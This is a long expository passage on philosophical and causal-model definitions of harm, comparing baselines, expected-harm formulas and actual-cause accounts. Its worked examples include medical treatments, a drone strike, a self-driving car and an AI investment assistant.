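Some evidence suggests that people judge outcomes against a level that depends on context. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people faced identical payoffs and probabilities but chose differently depending on whether the experimenters described the context as low-value or high-value. The context may have shifted people's default level. Rigoli and colleagues think it changed their utility function, and Beckers and colleagues concede that the results fit either explanation. Such experiments cannot establish which default is right.

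Richens and colleagues offer a case that a single default level of utility seems unable to handle. Alice keeps her golf clubs rather than giving them to Bob, as she is entitled to do. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. Suppose that Bob's utility is 0 if Eve robs him, 5 if she doesn't and he has no clubs, and 7 if she doesn't and he has clubs. Eve harmed Bob, so the default must be above 0. But then Alice harmed him too, because he ended up below the default and would have had 7 if she had given him the clubs. With default actions, we can compare Eve's robbery with no robbery, and Alice's decision with keeping the clubs, which is what she did, so only Eve did harm. Beckers and colleagues could use a different default for each person's action, but the default would then depend on the question, as it does for Richens and colleagues.

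A default level also has to change with a person's circumstances. If a thief takes half of someone's lottery winnings, the victim is still rich, which Richens and colleagues point out is not a bad condition to be in. To count the theft as a harm, one has to raise the default as soon as the victim wins. A default action needs no such adjustment, because not stealing leaves the victim with whatever they had.

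### Other replies to the omission problem

Some philosophers, including Norcross, let the context of a conversation determine the alternative. This explains how two people can disagree about whether Alice harmed Bob while agreeing on the facts. It is less helpful to someone who has to act. A doctor choosing a treatment may not be in a conversation with anyone, and the patient's family may later discuss the decision in a different context.

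Another reply is to accept that Alice harmed Bob by keeping her clubs but deny that she did anything wrong. This keeps the theory simple, and it is less strange than it sounds if harming is often permissible. But it implies that everyone harms a great many people all the time, since there is nearly always someone we could have helped. A rule against doing harm would then need so many exceptions that they, more than the rule, would determine which acts are wrong.

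Hanna has defended the counterfactual comparative account against the omission problem. De Villiers-Botha, in *Harm* (2018), argues that his defence fails, and that the account is wrong because it cannot allow for assumptions about well-being that people bring to their judgements of harm. Justin Klocksiem proposed a new solution in 2022, and *Doing Harm* raised three sets of problems for it.

Bradley thinks that moral theories should do without the concept of harm and use better-behaved notions instead. For many calculations this would be easy. We could say that lending leaves Bob 5 better off than doing nothing would and 5 worse off than giving would, without calling it a harm or a benefit. But anyone who thinks that a harm should count for more than a lost benefit of the same size still has to distinguish the two, which means choosing a baseline, even if they call it something else.

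### Whether the baseline assumes the answer

The shop clerk harms Bob because she owes him the clubs, whereas Alice owes him nothing and so does not harm him. A critic could object that the moral judgement is made first and the calculation only repeats it. Richens and colleagues reply that their default is only a baseline for comparison and need not be the morally preferable action. This is true of their definition, but in solving the omission problem they choose each default by asking whether Alice has an ethical obligation to hand over the clubs.

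Immerman considers an account that explicitly uses a moral baseline. It says that an agent harms someone by leaving them worse off than if the agent had done the moral minimum, which means meeting one's obligations without going beyond them. If one of those obligations is to do no harm, the account is circular, because it defines harm in terms of obligations.

The account also gets some cases wrong. Suppose an angry dog is about to attack a toddler, and the parent can stop it only by throwing a rock, which injures the dog. The parent had a duty to throw the rock, so the account implies that the dog suffered no harm, but it did. The account can also imply harm where there seems to be none overall. Suppose Alice promised Bob a loan worth 5 to him but lends him only enough to be worth 3. Compared with the promised loan, she has harmed him by 2. But he is still 3 better off than if she had left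 him alone, so it would be odd to say that she harmed him overall. Immerman concludes that a baseline must allow an action to harm someone without violating an obligation, and the reverse.

Using custom instead of duty avoids some of the circularity, because we can find out what people normally do without judging whether they should. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, define the harm of a new treatment by comparing it with the existing standard of care. (They also show that comparing treatments in pairs can rank them in a circle.) But customs can be bad. When bleeding was standard care, a slightly less dangerous new treatment would have counted as harmless, even if patients did better with no treatment.

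The charge is therefore serious for anyone who hopes to derive duties from facts about harm, but less so for someone who takes the duties as given and wants to know how much harm breaking them caused. The guidelines required the doctor to give Treatment 1, but it took a causal model to work out that the patient would have survived with probability 0.6.

### The best alternative

If we compare an action with the best alternative for the person affected, we seem to need only the options and their utilities, not duties or customs. But then every action that is less than the best for him harms him. For example, if Alice can give Bob money, she harms him by merely lending it to him. No action can count as a benefit either, because none can leave him better off than the best one.

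The amount of harm can also depend on which actions are available. If Alice cannot afford to give the money away, lending is her best option and does no harm. If she can also pay off Bob's mortgage, which is worth 50 to him, lending does a harm of 45. The 16% harm that Beckers and colleagues attribute to Treatment 1 depends on the available options in the same way. If the baseline is any better alternative, adding an option can likewise make a harmless action harmful. If the baseline is a fixed default action, the harm of lending stays the same no matter how many options Alice has.

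Richens and colleagues object that medicine doesn't use the word "harm" this way. Researchers measure a drug's harms by comparing patients who take it with a control group, and they don't give everyone in the control group the ideal treatment for that individual. If Treatment 1 works less well than Treatment 2 on some patients, researchers would normally call it less effective for those patients, and would call it harmful only if it were worse than no treatment. Richens and colleagues allow that comparing with the ideal treatment may suit a doctor who can tell in advance how each patient will respond.

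Using the best alternative to guide a choice is also circular. To sort an action's consequences into good and bad, we need to know which alternative is best, and to know that, we must already have ranked the actions, which settles the choice. The sorting can still be useful afterwards, for example to explain to Alice what Bob lost through her decision, but it cannot help her make the decision. Doing nothing, a default action and a default level of utility all avoid this problem, because we can specify them before we know which action is best.

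Uncertainty seems to avoid this problem, because an action can be the best on average without being the best in every background state. For example, a doctor can give Treatment 2 or nothing. The drug is better on average, but doing nothing is better for the ten patients in a hundred who have the mild disease and cannot tolerate the drug. Giving the drug harms nobody if the baseline is the action that is best on average, because the drug is then compared with itself, but it harms those ten if the baseline is the best action in each background state. Withholding the drug harms forty patients under either baseline, but it benefits the ten only if the baseline is the action that is best on average.

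*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm for this kind of situation. It compares two actions and counts a person as harmed if the action that does better on average gives them a worse outcome than the other would have. The harm rate is the proportion of people harmed in this way, which is 10% for Treatment 2 compared with no treatment. The actions are first ranked by their averages, and the harm rate then adds how many people do worse under the better policy, which the ranking does not show.

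Minimizing average harm relative to the best action in each background state, however, is the same as maximizing average utility. Harm in this sense is the gap between the highest utility available in a state and the utility the chosen action brings, which decision theorists call regret. The highest utility available in each state doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the action with the highest average utility always has the smallest average gap.

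For example, suppose the two treatments' effects are independent, and a doctor could give every patient an option that would save them, if there was one. Then 96 patients in a hundred would survive. Treatment 1 and Treatment 2 each save 80, so each falls short by 16, and the comparison no longer distinguishes the drug that kills from the drug that doesn't. Beckers and colleagues arrive at 20% for Treatment 2 because they include the four patients whom the drug kills but whom no option would have saved. The difference comes from their notion of an actual cause, not from the baseline.

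### Which alternatives were available

No doctor could save those 96 patients without knowing how each would respond to each drug. A causal model still allows such alternatives, because an intervention can set any variable to any value. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) calls the difference between what a model lets us set and what an agent could do the intervention–feasibility gap.

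They illustrate it with an alarm. A person aborts a process if the alarm goes off and there is enough time to respond. If nobody aborts the process, something bad happens. When the alarm goes off with too little time to respond, the person can't prevent the bad outcome, even though setting the variable for aborting to 1 in the model does prevent it. The useful question is why there was so little time, and the answer might be the speed of the automation or the design of the warning.

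Chakraborty and colleagues keep the equations of the causal model and restrict the alternatives. Each agent controls only some variables. Each action uses resources, such as time or money, and has a condition that must hold before the agent can perform it, which may depend on what the agent can observe. An alternative counts as available only if a sequence of permitted actions, within the agent's resources, would bring it about. If every action is permitted and uses no resources, the agent can do anything to the variables it controls that an ordinary intervention could do. They prove that checking whether an alternative is available is NP-complete, even for sequences of limited length, which means that no known method is fast for all large models.

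Limited knowledge restricts which policies are available, just as limited money restricts which actions are. Suppose again that a doctor can give Treatment 2 or nothing. The doctor can follow the policy "Give the drug only to patients who can tolerate it" only if there is a test for tolerance. With the test, 80 patients in a hundred take the drug and survive, and half of the other 20 recover without it, so 90 survive. If everyone gets the drug, ten more patients die than under this policy. Without a test, the doctor can save those ten only by withholding the drug from everybody, and then the forty patients it would have saved die.

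But even when there was no test, the drug harmed the ten people it killed, because they would otherwise have lived, whatever the doctor knew. Whether an alternative was available matters when we judge the doctor or advise on what to do next. To find out whether a patient was harmed, we can set the action variable to a value that the doctor had no reason to choose. We have to allow such comparisons anyway if events that nobody chooses, such as the falling branch in Immerman's example, can do harm.

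People may also disagree about which policy to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital whose automated system reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family is asking about the best action for this patient, so they compare the system's reading with what a doctor would probably have found. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy on average, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy.

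### When someone has predicted the choice

Even when everyone agrees on the alternative, there may be more than one way to represent it in the model. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, an agent can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if they expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Suppose the agent takes both boxes, as predicted, and gets $1,000.

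If we set the action variable to taking only the closed box, the prediction stays the same, because the action doesn't affect it. The agent would have got nothing, so taking both boxes benefited the agent by $1,000. But we could instead set a variable for the agent's disposition, which affects both the prediction and the action. If the agent had been disposed to take only the closed box, it would have contained $1,000,000, so taking both boxes harmed the agent by $999,000.

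The same thing can happen when the choice affects somebody else. Suppose that Eve knows Alice well and wants to help Bob only if Alice won't. Last week Eve would have sent Bob a gift worth 8 to him if she had expected Alice to do nothing, but she correctly expected Alice to lend him money, so she sent nothing. If we change only Alice's action to doing nothing, Bob has 0, because Eve has already made her decision, so lending benefited him by 5. If we instead change Alice's disposition so that she would do nothing, Eve would have expected that and sent the gift. Bob would then have 8, so lending appears to have harmed him by 3.

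Causal decision theorists set the action, which seems right for judging what Alice did. By the time she lent the money, Eve's gift was no longer possible, and Alice could affect only whether Bob had 5 or 0. Setting the disposition instead measures how Bob fares because Alice is the sort of person who lends. That is relevant if Alice is choosing what sort of person to be while Eve is still deciding.

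A variable earlier in the causal model can affect many actions at once. Suppose that every doctor in a country follows the same written protocol, and drug companies decide what to manufacture by predicting what the protocol will recommend. Setting one doctor's action changes one patient's treatment, while setting the protocol changes every patient's treatment and may also change which drugs exist. Comparing protocols can therefore identify harms that comparing a single doctor's options would not.

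## Computing how much harm an action does

Richens and colleagues calculate an action's harm by comparing it with a chosen baseline action in each background state. If the person would have had more utility under the baseline, the harm in that state is the difference. Otherwise it is zero. They then average the harm over the background states, weighting each state by its probability given the evidence.

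Write Yₐ(u) for the outcome of the action in background state u, Y₀(u) for the outcome of the baseline action in the same state, and e for the evidence. The harm is

h = Σ P(u | e) × max{0, U(Y₀(u)) − U(Yₐ(u))}

and the benefit is

b = Σ P(u | e) × max{0, U(Yₐ(u)) − U(Y₀(u))},

where both sums run over the background states. (The original formula also lets utility depend on the action itself, which matters if a treatment is unpleasant, for example.)

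Because we take the maximum before averaging, the patients whom Treatment 2 saves do not cancel out those it kills.

The formula separates good effects from bad ones across background states, but combines them within each state. The footballer with the twisted ankle has a benefit of 7 and a harm of 0 because she is better off overall in her background state.

The evidence can be anything we know about the case. Suppose a doctor can tell mild disease from severe. For a patient with the mild form, Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.2 and no benefit, because the patient would recover anyway. For a patient with the severe form, it has an expected benefit of 0.8 and no harm. A doctor who cannot tell the two forms apart has to average these figures, giving an expected harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4.

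After the treatment, we can use the patient's outcome as evidence when calculating expected harm and benefit. Half of the patients who survive Treatment 2 had the severe form and would have died without the treatment, so the expected benefit to a survivor is 0.5. The expected harm to a patient who died is also 0.5. When survival is all that matters, statisticians call this expected harm the probability of necessity.

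Expected harm also depends on whose probabilities we use. A doctor who wrongly believes that everyone tolerates Treatment 2 expects it to do no harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm that an AI system itself expects from a decision, compared with a baseline decision. The paper proves that the system's observed behaviour limits what this expected harm could be, so an outsider can estimate it roughly without seeing the system's internal model of the world.

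### Benefit minus harm

Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the baseline. The proof is short. For any number d,

max{0, d} − max{0, −d} = d.

If d is positive, the first term is d and the second is 0. If d is negative, the first term is 0 and the second is −d, so subtracting it leaves d. Now let d be U(Yₐ(u)) − U(Y₀(u)), the amount by which the action beats the baseline in background state u. The left-hand side is then the benefit minus the harm in that state. Multiplying by the probability of each state and adding up gives

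E[b] − E[h] = EU(a) − EU(a₀),

where a is the action and a₀ the baseline action.

Both expected utilities must use the same probabilities for the background states, so in practice they must be computed for the same patients. Suppose doctors give Treatment 2 mainly to severe cases, so that 80% of the patients who take it have the severe form, while 80% of those who don't have the mild form. Then 80% of each group survive, so comparing the groups suggests that the drug has no effect, even though only 20% of the patients who took it would have survived without it. The drug benefits 64% of them and harms 4%, a net gain of 60 percentage points. Richens and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that no unobserved factor affects both the choice of action and the outcome.

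According to the equation, an action's expected utility stays the same if the harm and the good it does increase by the same amount. Someone who maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to the extra harm, so Richens and colleagues propose a penalty for harm.

### The two treatments in full

To compare the treatments with each other as well as with no treatment, we need to know how their effects overlap. In the model Richens and colleagues use, the severity of the disease, the effectiveness of Treatment 1 and the patient's tolerance for Treatment 2 are independent. In mild cases it makes no difference whether Treatment 1 works, so patients fall into six groups.

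| Group | Patients in 100 | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, tolerates Treatment 2 | 40 | Lives | Lives | Lives |
| Mild, does not tolerate it | 10 | Lives | Lives | Dies |
| Severe, Treatment 1 works, tolerates Treatment 2 | 24 | Dies | Lives | Lives |
| Severe, Treatment 1 works, does not tolerate Treatment 2 | 6 | Dies | Lives | Dies |
| Severe, Treatment 1 fails, tolerates Treatment 2 | 16 | Dies | Dies | Lives |
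| Severe, Treatment 1 fails, does not tolerate Treatment 2 | 4 | Dies | Dies | Dies |

Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 saves the 24 and the 6 and kills nobody, so its expected benefit is 0.3 and its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 saves the 24 and the 16 but kills the 10 mild patients who cannot tolerate it, so its expected benefit is 0.4 and its expected harm is 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, which matches the increase in survival from 50% to 80%.

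We can get the same figures by starting from the outcomes. Of the 80 patients who survive Treatment 1, 30 had the severe form, so the expected benefit to a survivor is 30/80, or 0.375. Since 80% survive, the expected benefit before treatment is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. Treatment 2 has the same survival rate, but a survivor is more likely to have been saved by it.

### Outcomes that vary by degree

Patients in this example either live or die, so expected harm is the proportion of patients harmed. When outcomes vary by degree, expected harm also depends on the size of each loss. Richens and colleagues describe an investor, Alice, who puts $80 into the stock market. Her return is normally distributed with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can leave the investment alone, multiply it by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and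 give her back her $80. We measure utility in dollars and use leaving the investment alone as the baseline.

Multiplying the investment by 20 also multiplies any loss by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000, which is a harm of $1,900. To find the expected harm, we have to average such losses over all the returns she might have had. If one random factor moves the return up or down under both options, there is a formula for this. Let m be the mean return under the action minus the mean under the baseline, and let s be the size of the difference between their standard deviations. Then

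E[h] = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. Multiplying the investment by 20 makes m and s both 1,900.

| Option | Expected return | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | $158 | $2,058 |
| Clever trade | $110 | $0 | $10 |
| Cancel | $80 | $51 | $31 |

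Cancelling does harm because Alice misses any return above $80 she would have made. (Richens and colleagues' expression for this harm has a sign reversed and comes to $31, which is the benefit.) The clever trade does no harm. Alice may still lose money, but if she does, she would have lost $10 more without the trade.

But the expected returns alone don't determine these harms. Suppose the assistant moved Alice's money into a different investment, with the same standard deviation and a mean of $110, whose returns were independent of the first investment's. Her expected return would be the same as with the clever trade, but the expected harm would be about $52, because the new investment would often do worse than the old one would have. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that an action can be better on average than an alternative and still do a lot of harm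 if the difference between their outcomes varies widely from case to case.

### Changing the baseline

The treatments' harms and benefits change when we compare them with something other than no treatment.

| Baseline | Harm of Treatment 1 | Benefit of Treatment 1 | Harm of Treatment 2 | Benefit of Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
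| Treatment 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between the two treatments | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Best option for each patient | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

Suppose the baseline is the action with the highest expected utility. Every action's expected harm is then at least as large as its expected benefit. An action can have zero expected harm only if its expected benefit is also zero, which means that it gives the same utility as the baseline in every background state that could occur.

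With this baseline, the action that is best on average therefore still ranks first, even for someone who gives harm extra weight. Separating harm from benefit may change only how the other actions rank against each other.

Here the two treatments tie for best on average, so either could be the baseline, and whichever we pick has zero harm. Richens and colleagues allow a default policy that involves chance, so we can treat the treatments equally by choosing the baseline with a coin toss. Each treatment then has a harm of 0.08, so an action can do harm even though the default policy sometimes selects it.

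If the baseline is instead the best action in each background state, no action can beat it, so benefit is always zero and expected harm is expected regret. Writing U* for the highest utility available in each state, we get

E[h] = E[U*] − EU(a).

Since E[U*] is the same for every action, ranking actions by expected harm gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. In the example, E[U*] is 0.96, so the expected harm is 0.16 for either treatment and 0.46 for not treating. Giving harm extra weight widens the gaps between the actions but doesn't change their order.

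The figure of 0.16 depends on the assumption that the two drugs' effects are independent. Of the fifty patients with the severe form, Treatment 1 fails on twenty, and ten cannot tolerate Treatment 2. Each treatment would have a harm of 0.10 if all ten were among the twenty, and 0.20 if none were. Either way, each treatment would still save 80% of patients, so we could not determine which figure was right from separate trials of the two drugs.

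### Where the 16% and 20% come from

The definition that gives Beckers and colleagues their 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2 considers every alternative action, like the comparison with the best option for each patient. But because it relies on actual causes, it also lets us hold some facts as they were when we change the action. The amount of harm in a background state is

max{0, min(d, u′) − u},

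where u is the actual utility, d is the default level of utility, and u′ is the highest utility that an alternative action would have led to, with or without some other facts held fixed. Here survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default level is 1, so each death that an action causes in this sense is a harm of 1.

The 16% for Treatment 1 are the patients Treatment 2 would have saved. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100, and Treatment 1 would have saved 16 of them. The other 4 would have died whatever the doctor did, so on a plain comparison Treatment 2 did not harm them.

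But the drug killed these four before the disease could. We can represent this by adding a variable K to the model, which is 1 if the disease kills the patient and 0 otherwise. Since the drug killed these four, K was 0 for them. If we change the action to no treatment and hold K at 0, the patient has no reaction and does not die of the disease, so the patient survives. The drug therefore counts as an actual cause of all twenty deaths, and its harm is 0.2.

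Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse for the person. Richens and colleagues describe strict harm as essentially their own measure with a cut-off at the default utility and the baseline action that gives the most harm. The four patients are a counterexample. Treatment 2 strictly harms them, because without it they would also have been dead and so no worse off, but Richens and colleagues' formula assigns them no harm under any baseline action.

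The gap between 16% and 20% also depends on how we model the way Treatment 2 kills. If the doctor gives the same four patients Treatment 1, they die of the disease and have no reaction to Treatment 2. Suppose the model has a separate variable for the reaction, and Treatment 2 stops the disease in everyone, including those who die of the reaction. We can then change the action to Treatment 2 while holding the reaction at "did not happen", and each patient survives. Treatment 1 would therefore count as an actual cause of these four deaths, and its harm would also be 20%. To keep the figure at 16%, we must rule out this comparison, for example by assuming that Treatment 2 does not stop the disease in the patients it kills. Trials would find the same survival rates under either assumption.

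If we count harm by actual causes, benefit minus harm also no longer equals the change in expected utility. Of every 100 patients, Treatment 2 saves 40 who would have died without treatment and kills 20. Subtracting all 20 deaths gives a net gain of 20 percentage points, but survival rises by 30. The difference is the ten severe patients who die of the drug and would otherwise have died of the disease. They count as harmed although their utility is the same either way. Richens and colleagues regard this mismatch as a reason not to define harm by actual causes, but anyone who thinks the drug harmed those ten patients will find the mismatch acceptable.

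### Whether Treatment 1 harms anyone

Richens and colleagues hold that Treatment 1 harms nobody and is merely less effective for the patients whom only Treatment 2 would have saved. They also object that Beckers and colleagues sometimes weight background states when averaging harm, without a systematic way of choosing the weights. However, on Beckers and colleagues' account, Treatment 1 is harmful whenever a background state with positive probability and positive weight contains a patient whom Treatment 2 would have saved, so this verdict does not depend on which positive weights are chosen.

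The argument for the 16% figure starts from the doctor's actual options. If both drugs are available, nobody is considering leaving the patient untreated, and measuring harm against no treatment leaves out the deaths that depend on which drug the doctor chooses. A relative of one of the sixteen patients could truthfully say that the patient would be alive if the doctor had chosen the other drug.

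But a doctor who can't tell the patients apart can't use this fact to save lives. Switching everyone from Treatment 1 to Treatment 2 would save those sixteen and kill sixteen others, namely the ten mild patients and the six severe ones who need Treatment 1 and cannot tolerate Treatment 2. If a test could identify the first sixteen, giving them Treatment 1 anyway would be a serious failing, and the 16% would measure how many lives were lost as a result. Even then, one could call this a failure to save them, as one would if the doctor had given them nothing.

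Richens and colleagues' appeal to medical practice is less decisive than it first seems. Both drugs lower the risk of death from 50% in the control group to 20%, so if we compare only these risks, neither drug does harm and there is no difference between them.

Richens and colleagues note that interpreting risks as harms requires assuming that a patient who died after treatment would have had the same chance of surviving untreated as the control group. That chance is 50%, and 20% of patients die after taking either drug, so the assumption gives both drugs a harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. That value is correct for Treatment 2, because tolerance for the drug is independent of how severe the disease is, but wrong for Treatment 1, because everyone who dies after taking it had the severe form.

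Doctors can tell the drugs apart by recording the cause of each death. They would then report no fatal reactions to Treatment 1 and a 20% rate of fatal reactions to Treatment 2. These figures match the harm that Richens and colleagues calculate for Treatment 1 and that Beckers and colleagues calculate for Treatment 2.

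## When something else would have done the same damage

Simply comparing Treatment 2 with no treatment implies that it did not harm the severe patients it killed, because the disease would have killed them anyway. Philosophers call it pre-emption when one cause does the damage that a back-up cause would otherwise have done.

Beckers and colleagues describe a military example. Rebels camped near a refugee camp are about to attack it and kill everyone there. A drone cannot tell the two camps apart. It bombs one because its software calculates that this gives the refugees the highest expected utility, but it hits the refugee camp and kills everyone there. If it had not dropped the bomb, the rebels would have killed the same people. With life worth 1 and death worth 0, each refugee has a utility of 0 under both actions, so a plain comparison implies, implausibly, that the bombing did no harm.

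Taking the time of death into account helps only a little. If the rebels would have attacked an hour later, the bomb shortened each refugee's life by an hour, and under a plain comparison the harm to each is that one hour. In an example from Ben Bradley that Beckers and colleagues also discuss, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body, so the heart attack shortened his life by only a millisecond.

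Overdetermination is a related problem, in which two causes operate together and either would have been enough. Suppose two drones bomb the refugees at the same moment, and each bomb could kill everyone alone. If only one drone had attacked, all the refugees would still have died. A plain comparison therefore implies that neither drone did any harm, although the refugees would have lived if neither had attacked.

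Philosophers of causation already knew about these problems. David Lewis used pre-emption to argue that one event can cause another that would have happened anyway. Beckers and colleagues think that the comparative account of harm fails for the same reason as the corresponding account of causation and that the same remedy works for both.

### When an event is an actual cause

The remedy is to hold some facts as they were while changing the action. Beckers and colleagues use the modified Halpern–Pearl definition of actual cause, named after the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They put it in contrastive form, which means that it compares what the agent did with a particular alternative, and the outcome with another particular outcome. In a given background state, doing x rather than x′ is an actual cause of outcome o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

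1. The agent did x, and the outcome was o.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing the action to x′ while holding those variables at their actual values leads to o′, which is different from o.
3. The cause has no unnecessary parts, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

If the set in condition 2 is empty, the condition asks only what would have happened otherwise, which lawyers call the but-for test. If the set contains variables, holding them fixed can stop a back-up cause from taking over. We may hold them only at their actual values, so we can't invent helpful circumstances. Condition 3 matters only when a cause consists of several variables. If dropping a match started a fire, condition 3 prevents us from naming the dropped match and somebody's whistling as its joint cause.

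We can apply the definition to the drone by adapting the equations that Beckers and colleagues give for Batman's heart attack. B is 1 if the drone bombs the refugees, and R is 1 if the rebels are ready to attack. H is 1 if the bomb kills the refugees, K is 1 if the rebels kill them, and D is 1 if they die.

- H = B
- K = R × (1 − H)
- D = max(H, K)

In fact B, R, H and D were all 1, and K was 0 because the rebels had nobody left to kill. If we change only B to 0, then H becomes 0, K becomes 1 and the refugees still die. But if we also hold K at 0, they live. Bombing the refugees rather than holding fire is therefore an actual cause of their being dead rather than alive. The rebels' readiness is not an actual cause, because changing R to 0 makes no difference while the bomb still falls. It is not part of a larger cause either, because the bombing meets the conditions without it.

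This result depends on including H and K in the model. If the modeller leaves them out and writes D = max(B, R), the only fact left to hold fixed is that the rebels were ready. The refugees then die even without the bomb, so the bombing is no longer an actual cause. The shorter equation would be correct for two drones that strike at the same moment, so a modeller who uses it for the drone and the rebels is treating pre-emption as overdetermination. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can dispute such modelling choices, but argue that people must first make the causal structure explicit.

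With two drones, neither bombing is an actual cause by itself, because the other bomb was powerful enough to kill the refugees and we have to hold that fact fixed. But if we change both actions at once, the refugees live, so the pair of bombings is an actual cause. Beckers and colleagues call each bombing part of a cause.

### From actual causes to harm

Beckers and colleagues define harm by adding utilities. An action harms someone if both of these conditions hold:

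- The outcome has a lower utility for that person than the default level.
- Doing this action rather than some alternative was an actual cause of this outcome rather than a better one.

If the refugees' default is to be alive, the drone harms them. When two drones bomb them at once, the two bombings together harm them, but neither does by itself.

Beckers and colleagues' definition requires a better outcome for comparison, and does not count every action that causes an outcome below the default as harmful, because the default may be unattainable. Some diseases can be cured only temporarily. A patient who has successful surgery for one of them is still below the default of being alive and healthy, but the surgery did not harm them.

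They make the same point with a case from Carlson and colleagues. Barney can take pill A on Monday and pill B on Tuesday. Both pills together would cure him fully, pill A alone would cure him partly, and pill B alone would not help. He wrongly believes that pill A works best alone, so he takes only that. Taking pill A caused an outcome below the default of a full cure, but it did not harm him, because without it he would have had no cure. The definition does imply that not taking pill B harmed him, which seems right.

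In their 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues still measure the amount of harm as max{0, min(d, u′) − u}. For each refugee, the actual utility u is 0, and the default d and the best alternative utility u′ (with K held at 0) are both 1, so the harm is 1.

Holding fire does no harm by this formula, because no alternative would have saved the refugees from the rebels. So a drone that knew which camp was which would have a reason not to bomb the refugees, even though they were going to die anyway. This result will appeal to people who think an agent should avoid being the one who kills, but people who care only about how the refugees fare will see no use for it.

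### The car that hits the fence

The self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. Beckers and colleagues give the driver, Bob, a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. If the car had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car, so the same plain comparison implies, surprisingly, that steering into the fence benefited Bob by 0.5.

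But the car did not hit the stationary car. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the steering, the car hits nothing and Bob is unhurt. Steering into the fence is therefore an actual cause of his mild injury. With a default of 1, the steering harmed him by 0.5. Carlson and colleagues judge a very similar case to be harmless.

Beckers and colleagues account for such judgements by defining strict harm, which also requires that the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would not have left the person worse off. Doing nothing would have left Bob worse off, so the steering harmed him but did not strictly harm him. The manufacturer can admit the harm and still argue that it was justified. But if Bob is right that an alert would have let him avoid both collisions, the steering did strictly harm him.

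Beckers and colleagues leave the extra condition out of their formula for the amount of harm because they think it rarely matters, though they note that one could include it. In the car example, the condition can determine which action is less harmful. Suppose the car has only two options and the fence injures Bob slightly more, so that his utility is 0.4.

| Action | Bob's utility | Amount of harm | Amount of strict harm |
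|---|---|---|---|
| Steer into the fence | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Doing nothing has a harm of only 0.4, because its alternative is the fence and no fact we could hold fixed would make that alternative better. A car designed to minimise harm by this formula would therefore hit the stationary car and injure Bob more severely. Beckers and colleagues intend the formula partly for finding the least harmful option, and anyone who uses it that way would do better to include the condition for strict harm.

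Even strict harm can involve comparison with an outcome nobody could have brought about. In another of their examples, an agent must choose which of two children will live, and cares equally about both. Suppose the agent saves the first child. If we hold that child's survival fixed and change the choice, both children live. The choice therefore strictly harmed the agent, and the opposite choice would have done so too, although no choice could have saved both children.

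### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues think this freedom to hold facts fixed leads to false accusations. In their example, a soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to rescue him. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

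The officer could not have saved the soldier, because a sharpshooter was waiting to shoot if anyone attempted a rescue. But the sharpshooter did not in fact shoot. If we hold that fixed and make the officer swim out, the soldier lives, so staying on the bank is an actual cause of his death. The officer therefore harmed him if the default is to be alive, as it must be for the shooting itself to count as a harm.

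The condition for strict harm does not help, because a rescue attempt would have left the soldier no worse off than he was. The formula is also a bad guide to action, because an officer who used it to minimise harm would have to attempt a rescue that was bound to fail. It assigns a harm of 1 to staying on the bank and 0 to attempting the rescue, since the soldier would have drowned without the attempt.

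Richens and colleagues conclude that an action must be an actual cause of a bad outcome to count as harmful, but that this is not enough. They deal with pre-emption by leaving some causal routes out of the comparison rather than by relying on actual causation.

Beckers and colleagues reply with a simpler case in the 2024 journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. An officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot a suspected enemy. One soldier will obey, but the other is a spy who will do the opposite, so one of them will shoot the suspect whatever the officer decides. If the officer gives the order, it seems right to say that the officer caused the death. If the officer doesn't give the order, that claim seems much less plausible, yet the causal structure is the same. They regard this as an unsolved problem about causation in general and set it aside, though they mention the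 common remedy of adding norms to the analysis, such as one that separates ordering a shooting from not ordering one.

This may be the right diagnosis, but a definition of harm based on actual causes has the same problem. The remedy would require a second judgement about what is normal, in addition to the choice of default level.

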